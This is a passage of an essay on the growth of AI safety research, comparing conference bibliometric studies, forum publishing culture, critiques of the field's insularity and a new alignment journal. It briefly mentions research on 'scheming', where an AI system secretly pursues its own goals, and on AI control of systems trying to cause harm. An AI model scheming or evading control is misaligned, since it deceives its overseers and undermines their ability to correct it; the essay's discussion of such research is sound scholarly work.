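Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same pattern in 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The share again rose most between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%.

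The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two studies share three conferences and both used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro checked their results with a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as possible safety or ethics work. For the papers they kept, they agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim, but much of that agreement could have come from both models usually answering yes. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements in the samples and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Labeling errors could easily shift the total for one year, but they would have to change a great deal over time to produce a thirteenfold rise in the share.

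Growth came mainly from outside the organizations that had built the field. The 2026 tracker searched the full text of safety papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. The share of papers with such a link fell from 56% in 2019 (five of nine) to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 that could be retrieved), although the number of linked papers grew thirtyfold. Open Philanthropy was by far the most common philanthropic funder, credited in 120 papers over the whole period.

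The tracker's makers estimate that they missed about 10% of organizational links, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. A larger uncertainty is how the remaining papers' authors came to the subject. They might be academics who found it through a bridging survey, through other academic papers, or because they were studying language models. Some may have read LessWrong for years without joining a listed organization.

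The new papers also cover a different mix of topics than the forums do. Agent foundations accounts for 27 of the tracker's 2,328 papers, or 1.2%, and for 37 of the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro identified. In the 2022 comparison of posts and preprints, the foundations group was the largest. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference is probably too large for definitions alone to explain. The conference figures don't show whether reviewers rejected agent foundations work, its authors never submitted it, or fewer people were doing it.

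Other topics besides agent foundations are also rare at conferences. The tracker found 34 papers on scheming and deception, three on biological risks, and only nine on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Neither conference study covers workshop papers, preprints, reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears. A newcomer who read only the conference papers would learn a lot about interpretability but little about several of the risks that alignment researchers discuss most.

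The conference data also suggest that safety and ethics research did not grow closer as safety research expanded. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. Only 63 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in their sample. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

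Silva and Oduro are particularly concerned with racism against Black people. They argue that the prevailing definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race in the abstract, and none named Black communities. This result follows partly from Silva and Oduro's own definitions, which usually put social bias under ethics. To reduce that problem, they also recorded the vocabulary each paper used, regardless of its category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

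Some of those papers would have been well suited to connecting alignment research with academic work. They found that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. Such harm might count as a side effect of a safety measure in the terms of *Concrete Problems*, but the papers presented it as an ethical issue. Silva and Oduro's figures come only from titles and abstracts, so they may miss discussions of race later in a paper.

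### Rival explanations for the growth

The simplest alternative explanation for the increase in safety papers is that AI research as a whole grew. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in all five subfields it examined, and suggests deep learning and larger datasets as likely causes. At the tracker's three conferences, the number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold between 2019 and 2026. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, there would have been about 40 in 2026 instead of 999. General growth therefore explains only a small part of the increase.

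In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers without calculating a share, and found a significant rise in safety research from 2015. The rise began a year before *Concrete Problems* was published, so that survey can't have started it. It is hard to say what did, because the open letter by Russell and colleagues and the first large grants also date from 2015.

Language models are a much better explanation for the later growth. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the submission deadline for ICLR 2023 and about two months before the one for ICML. The 2024 conferences were the first for which researchers everywhere had time to react, and the tracker's safety share nearly tripled that year. By then, *Concrete Problems* was eight years old, the 2018 review was six and ARCHES was four. Surveys can have delayed effects, but it is very unlikely that all three took hold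 in the same year.

The tracker's largest categories are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Another 286 papers are about red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. Most alignment training and red-teaming now involves language models, which *Concrete Problems* barely mentions. Silva and Oduro also found that safety research moved over time from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models.

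Publication counts only partly match the surveys' priorities, which suggests that the surveys did not set the direction of research. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems from 2016, has its own category in the tracker, with 164 papers. ARCHES devoted 17 of its 29 directions to situations with several people or systems, but multi-agent safety has only 45 papers. Preference learning, which Critch expected companies to fund anyway, has many more papers, listed under alignment training.

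This test is somewhat unfair to the surveys because the tracker classes reliability separately from safety. Silva and Oduro do the same with research on making narrow or already deployed systems robust. Many papers on distributional shift and safe exploration would probably fall into these categories, so a researcher who followed *Concrete Problems* closely in 2019 could still be missing from the tracker's safety count. Fairness, which Critch rated highly, is also classed separately, and work on cooperation between machines may count as general AI research. The conference figures best show the rise of safety research concerned with highly capable models.

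Other studies define the field differently. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) groups safety with robustness and finds that these topics grew fastest in both papers and citations between 2020 and 2025. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, attributes growth since 2016 partly to advances in deep learning. The 2016 start coincides with the publication of *Concrete Problems*, but also with the spread of deep learning through the rest of AI.

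Researchers may instead have learned to describe ordinary work as safety research. A paper on making a chatbot refuse more requests might once have been presented as work on controlling text, and both conference studies rely on how researchers describe their work in abstracts. Silva and Oduro report that papers became more committed to safety as their number grew, which counts against this explanation, but they also judged commitment from abstracts, where researchers have good reason to sound committed. Relabelling could account for part of the increase without anyone being dishonest, since much work on language models serves both safety and other purposes.

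Funding is harder to rule out as a cause of the growth, because funders can pay for students, conferences and computers without appearing in a paper's acknowledgements, and the tracker searched only a limited part of each paper for mentions of funders. Still, the share of papers linked to safety organizations fell, which suggests that the field's original donors did not directly pay for most of the recent growth. University departments and technology companies had their own reasons to study systems that hundreds of millions of people were using.

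The explanations also overlap. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both helped write *Concrete Problems*, co-wrote a 2017 paper on training systems from human preferences. That work helped make alignment training a large research topic. They therefore contributed to a main cause of the growth, but mostly through technical research. That influence should not be credited to the survey, though the survey and the research may be connected.

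The tracker data are still consistent with the surveys having a modest early effect. Safety's share tripled between 2019 and 2022, before most researchers could have reacted to ChatGPT. The three surveys, new grants, better language models such as GPT-3 and a growing number of trained researchers are all plausible causes. There were only 48 safety papers in 2022, so a few active laboratories could have changed the total substantially, and yearly totals can't show which of these causes influenced them.

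### Studies that follow citations

None of the field-wide studies described above counts citations between forum posts and academic papers. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closer. It uses citations to group papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, but it draws on scholarly literature, so it maps connections within academia. *AI Safety ∩ AI/DL Research*, an analysis on the forecasting site Metaculus, also comes closer because it searches both forums and scholarly indexes, but it counts how often terms appear rather than citations. A shared term is weak evidence of contact, since the word "alignment" can also refer to lining up two medical images.

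| Study | Includes forum posts? | Counts citations? |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding AI alignment research* | Yes | Only to find comparison papers |
| Roytburg and Miller | No | No, co-authorship |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | No | No, but proposes it as future work |
| Silva and Oduro | No | No |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | No | No |
| CSET | No | Yes, between academic papers |
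| Metaculus | Yes | No, search terms |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh understandably left out blog posts, though they acknowledge that the newest safety research often appears there. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so even the papers were hard to collect, and adding thousands of posts would have made the job much harder.

Academic citations to blog posts can be measured. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (LSE Impact Blog, 2017) describes how the London School of Economics looked up citations to posts on its own academic blogs in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and interviewed some of the academics who had cited them. Several who cited the blogs regularly called themselves only "sporadic readers". A citation to a LessWrong post would likewise be poor evidence that the person citing it follows LessWrong.

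A similar study of alignment could compare how often papers on side effects cited forum posts before and after June 2016. It would also need a comparison topic that *Concrete Problems* did not cover. Otherwise, a rise in forum citations might only mean there were more posts to cite.

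## What researchers say about publishing and citing across the divide

Researchers have explained how they choose where to publish and what to cite, and many of their reasons would still apply after they read a very good survey. Machine learning researchers can learn from a survey that a relevant forum post exists, but the survey can't make the post look respectable in a reference list or give its writer a reason to turn it into a paper.

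### A forum instead of a journal

The Alignment Forum launched in October 2018, five months after the longer version of the 2018 review appeared online. Its founders, who also ran LessWrong, said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could allow "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

The AI Alignment Forum's founders built it for the 50 to 100 people they thought were working on the problem. Anyone could read it, but only members could post there directly. Others could post on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote their work. Before the launch, the founders asked 34 invited members to rate, from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and clearer explanations of earlier work 3.7. The members mostly wanted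 new work by people who already knew the background, which is reasonable for specialists but doesn't produce posts that outsiders can easily use.

The forum's own *Welcome & FAQ!*, written when the forum was almost three years old, reports that several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

Users disagreed about how open the forum was. Some pointed out that anyone can submit a paper to a conference, while others replied that writing a LessWrong post and messaging an administrator is much less trouble. One researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum, and worried about how colleagues would react to hearing of a great forum for AI safety where they couldn't post or comment.

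After 2013, MIRI tried to reach academics with technical papers, but in November 2018 it announced that its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI worried that some results might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to align it, and it wanted its researchers to think without having to explain themselves to outsiders. At the end of 2020, it said that the new research had largely failed. In 2024, it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

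MIRI kept publishing some agent foundations work. But Critch estimated that MIRI accounted for a large part of that field, so some of the newest ideas may have been impossible to cite, however well a survey had introduced the older ones.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the culture of AI safety

The best-known outside study of these habits is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. It appeared in 2024 in the online journal *First Monday*, in a special issue called *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Ahmed and colleagues call the people who work on AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and they wanted to know how such a community keeps itself going.

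The researchers began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund paid. The fund was a large donor to AI safety, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four places where the community produces and spreads ideas. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists these as online community-building (which covers web forums and career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A separate project asked people who work on alignment what they do all day and how they know they are making progress.

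The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums that debate the future of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Someone trained this way finds the field's ideas, research and job advice in the same few places. The student would learn little from a survey written to introduce alignment to academics, and might never need to look at an academic journal.

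In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people in the field post work that hasn't been peer reviewed, and that others build on it very quickly because they feel the problem is urgent. Progress is fast if the first post is right, but if it is wrong, several later posts may depend on it before anyone outside the field has looked at it.

In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed alongside the editors of the special issue, and Ahmed also described a reason to hide connections. Ahmed recalled a philosopher asking whether the community had a habit of disclosing its funding and ties, as people now expect of research paid for by tobacco companies. Ahmed answered that it had the opposite habit. The team had seen forum users suggest omitting or playing down a project's link to effective altruism, a movement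 that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and funds much of the field. Some forum users say openly that they sometimes prefer not to signal that they belong to a "somewhat weird group". Citing LessWrong sends that signal, so a researcher might use a post but cite something else.

The study is descriptive and doesn't compare AI safety with other young fields, many of which also have their own donors, favourite books and summer schools. Ahmed accepts part of this point. Asked whether the community distorts institutions such as think tanks and foundations, Ahmed told Overthink that the community uses them as they were designed to be used.

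The special issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several of its papers had been hard to publish, partly because earlier reviewers thought them too negative about the AI community. The contributors therefore reviewed each other's work, in what Metcalf called a "supportive" process. Alignment researchers similarly say they stay on their forums because ordinary reviewers don't appreciate what they are trying to do. Friendly review doesn't make the study wrong, but anyone who distrusts such review has reason to distrust it in both the special issue and the forums.

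A LessWrong post linking to the study received three comments. One was a complaint that the introduction came in large blocks of text and that its main point was hard to find. In another, the person who had posted the link replied that the paper was someone else's. The third was a recommendation to reformat abstracts to make them easier to read. None discussed whether the study was right. Three comments are too few to judge a community by, but they fit the study's description of a community that engages little with outsiders.

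Frazier (2024), a law professor, gives a fuller reply in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. He argues that the community includes people from many countries and professions, among them computer scientists, lawyers and AI developers, and that this protects it from being dismissed as insular. But Frazier defines membership by shared worries and compares the community to a lump of play-doh, which takes the shape of whoever held it last. The community therefore looks broad partly because it includes people who have merely "raised similar doubts", such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and who may never have read the Alignment Forum.

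Ordinary papers may not get much outside checking either. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers on subjects such as red-teaming and interpretability. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also a little unfair to new papers, which nobody has had time to replicate. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not compare them with other AI papers, but a larger study with a second coder is under way.

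### From post to preprint

Supporters on LessWrong gave several reasons for putting the best forum posts on arXiv. They said an arXiv paper is easier to cite than a forum post and looks better in the reference list of a paper meant for a machine learning conference. It also gives its writer clearer credit and reaches people who would never visit the forum, some of whom may cite it and bring it more readers. A former research consultant added that searches for evidence to give companies and governments almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases didn't index.

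They also said that submitting a post that already looks like a paper might take less than an hour. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv usually needed under 15 minutes, but other people had less encouraging experiences.

| Forum work | Reported cost of turning it into a paper | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate | About 100 hours, shared by several people | On arXiv, with 7 citations in the first year and 50 more since |
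| Arguments for working on agent foundations | 89 hours for one author, 20 to 60 for the other | On arXiv |
| Neel Nanda's study of how a small network learns arithmetic | About $200 for formatting | arXiv rejected it twice |
| Steven Byrnes's introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI | A hired programmer | arXiv rejected it, so Byrnes used another archive |

The second row is the most precise because Issa Rice, who wrote the original post, logged the time. The post took less than 20 hours to write, not counting earlier reading and thinking, so converting it took more than four times as long. David Manheim, the co-author, thought much of the extra work was worthwhile because it went into more explanation, figures and citations, but that changing to a scholarly style and struggling with page margins added nothing of substance. This is a small piece of evidence that writing for an academic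 archive led to references the post had lacked.

Nanda's case shows how much appearances matter. arXiv's moderators turned down a PDF printed from the web page because it was a "blog post". Nanda then had it properly typeset, and they rejected that version too, without explanation. One moderator had apparently liked the content, and a paper based on the same research later appeared on arXiv and at a major machine learning conference, so the research was clearly good enough. Byrnes could only guess what had gone wrong, and suspected the casual tone, the funny pictures or a subject that crossed several fields.

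The moderators have reasons to be careful, as they are mostly volunteers who have to sort through a lot of poor work. One researcher who strongly supported the idea still advised against submitting any post that had taken less than about 300 hours. Manheim, who had also worked on the Goodhart paper, pointed out that the post behind it had taken far less time than that. Manheim had pushed for the post to become a paper and thought the exposure very worthwhile. The paper appears to be the classification that Everitt and colleagues cited in 2018. If so, turning the post into a paper brought a forum idea directly into a bridging survey.

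It is harder to tell how much putting the post on arXiv contributed to those 57 citations, because nobody knows how many the post would have received by itself, and people tend to convert the posts they already think are good. Being on arXiv removes one obstacle to citing a post, but people still have to want to read it. When Manheim gave these figures, Google Scholar did not yet list any citations for Manheim's two other examples.

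### The argument over insularity

Three years after ARCHES came out, its co-author David Krueger wrote on LessWrong about why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* repeats the three reasons they tended to give Krueger:

1. Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
2. They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
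3. They were busy with other things, and nobody wanted to.

Only the third has much to do with time. The first is about who they were writing for, and the second is a skill that a reader of *Concrete Problems* would not learn just by finding out which problems matter. Krueger had explained such problems to AI researchers in more than 100 pages, and people in the alignment field still saw little reason to write for those researchers.

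These answers are good evidence of what researchers considered an acceptable excuse, and probably of some real obstacles. They are weaker evidence of why researchers behaved as they did, because someone who says "too busy" may also fear a bad review, and because Krueger was summarizing conversations rather than counting answers. They also don't show what would have happened if the same people had published. For example, an academic who says that LessWrong's tone is off-putting might ignore a politely written paper as well.

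Academics gave Transformer their own reasons for keeping away. Until quite recently, Krueger said, most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". LessWrong also has posts on transhumanism and on decisions based on what imaginary AIs might do. Krueger has warned that such material makes established researchers think the forum's users are very confident and know very little. A survey can leave that material out, as *Concrete Problems* did, but readers who follow its references to the forum will still find it.

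Transformer argues that the separation now does harm. Researchers, donors and company staff often live near each other, share friends and sometimes houses, and may mistake agreement for truth. One example is research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Some critics compare it to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes sign language, when researchers who badly wanted to see language were too ready to find it. These critics say much of the research comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI. The critics take the risk seriously themselves and want better evidence for it.

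Transformer is partly an insider. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. This is a potential conflict of interest, but here it makes the article's criticism more credible, because the criticism is aimed at the community that funds Transformer.

Critics sometimes underrate the case for publishing quickly and informally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". A warning about a model may be useless once the developer has replaced that model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described the perspective of someone who expects AGI within two years and feels there is no time to stand around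 writing.

Some criticisms of peer review apply even if AGI isn't coming so soon. Machine learning researchers of every kind now post preprints first, and Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organization FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews. A physicist on the Alignment Forum recalled that the only useful thing a reviewer had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation. Reviewers at a general conference may also know too little about alignment to judge whether a paper helps with it. On a forum, the few people who know enough can comment the same day, and everyone else can read their comments.

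Some evidence also counts against the charge of groupthink. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might think. Still, people who disagree about these questions can share assumptions that none of them question.

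The defence is convincing as a reason to post results online first, but much less so as a reason not to submit them to a journal later, since a researcher can post a result today and submit it next month. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that the economist Tyler Cowen advised people worried about AI to "Publish, publish, publish." Speed also doesn't explain missing references, because looking for closely related work takes far less time than peer review.

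Careers and money may bring the two sides together more than either argument does. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics who study language had taken up mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, because students needed advisers and funders were looking for people to fund. A 2026 sociology paper, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, mapped collaborations in AI safety and found that researchers with mixed credentials link universities to companies. These researchers already know both literatures and can cite either without a survey.

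Company limits on publishing are a different obstacle. According to Transformer, firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind began tightening control over what their staff could publish in about 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts, mostly for how they would look. Some researchers dropped projects they didn't expect to get through. Surveys and archives can do little to help others cite work that is never released.

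### The Alignment Journal

In March 2026 a group led by Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the Alignment Journal, the peer-reviewed journal that Hutter advises. It calls peer review "a crucial public good". Its founders think that general journals are slow and don't know the alignment literature, that machine learning conferences favour short-term results, and that forums give deep attention to only a few popular posts. The Alignment Forum's founders, however, had expected it to review work more thoroughly than a journal would.

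The new journal plans to pay its reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. In one proposed scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early, would therefore earn

2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 = $1,200

The reviewer could earn $300 more by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary printed next to the authors' own. It should describe the paper's weaknesses, who would benefit from the paper and how it relates to earlier work. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they say a typical American research paper costs to produce.

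They had already tried a cheaper version, at about $850 a paper, for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. One of those papers, by Abram Demski, is about updateless decision theory. It cites Wei Dai's original 2009 work, whereas MIRI's 2014 agenda cited a student's thesis. In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann explains what the paper adds to decision theory, warns that the theorems need strong assumptions, and says that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". A philosopher deciding whether to read or cite the paper would learn more from the abstract than from knowing the paper was accepted.

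The journal's founders want to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. A reviewer who knows the older literature can ask for a missing reference before a paper comes out. This would address the complaint about reinvention more directly than a survey, which helps only if researchers consult it. Paying reviewers may help attract them, but it could also make the journal look odd to universities. Government employees and some foreign students can't accept the money, so the founders plan to let reviewers give it to charity instead.

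When alignment researchers discussed an earlier proposal for an alignment journal, several thought it was a bad idea because it might cut the field off further from the rest of AI, and because a paper in a small new journal does little for an academic career. Some recalled that safety researchers had used an existing AGI journal mainly for work they couldn't publish elsewhere. The new journal's founders are responding to these concerns by setting high standards and offering what universities expect, including permanent identifiers for papers. A reader of their plans on LessWrong said the plans seemed to be written for people who already shared the forum's assumptions, and the founders agreed to use more conventional language.

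The journal will concentrate on theory at first and has no immediate plans to publish replications, so it won't do much about the lack of independent checks that Navaie found. The founders had funding for the first year and expected to take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest. They aimed eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. Even at that speed from the start, the journal would have been publishing for only about seven months by December 2026. Papers that cite its articles also take time to write and publish, so any effect on citation habits would barely have begun to show.
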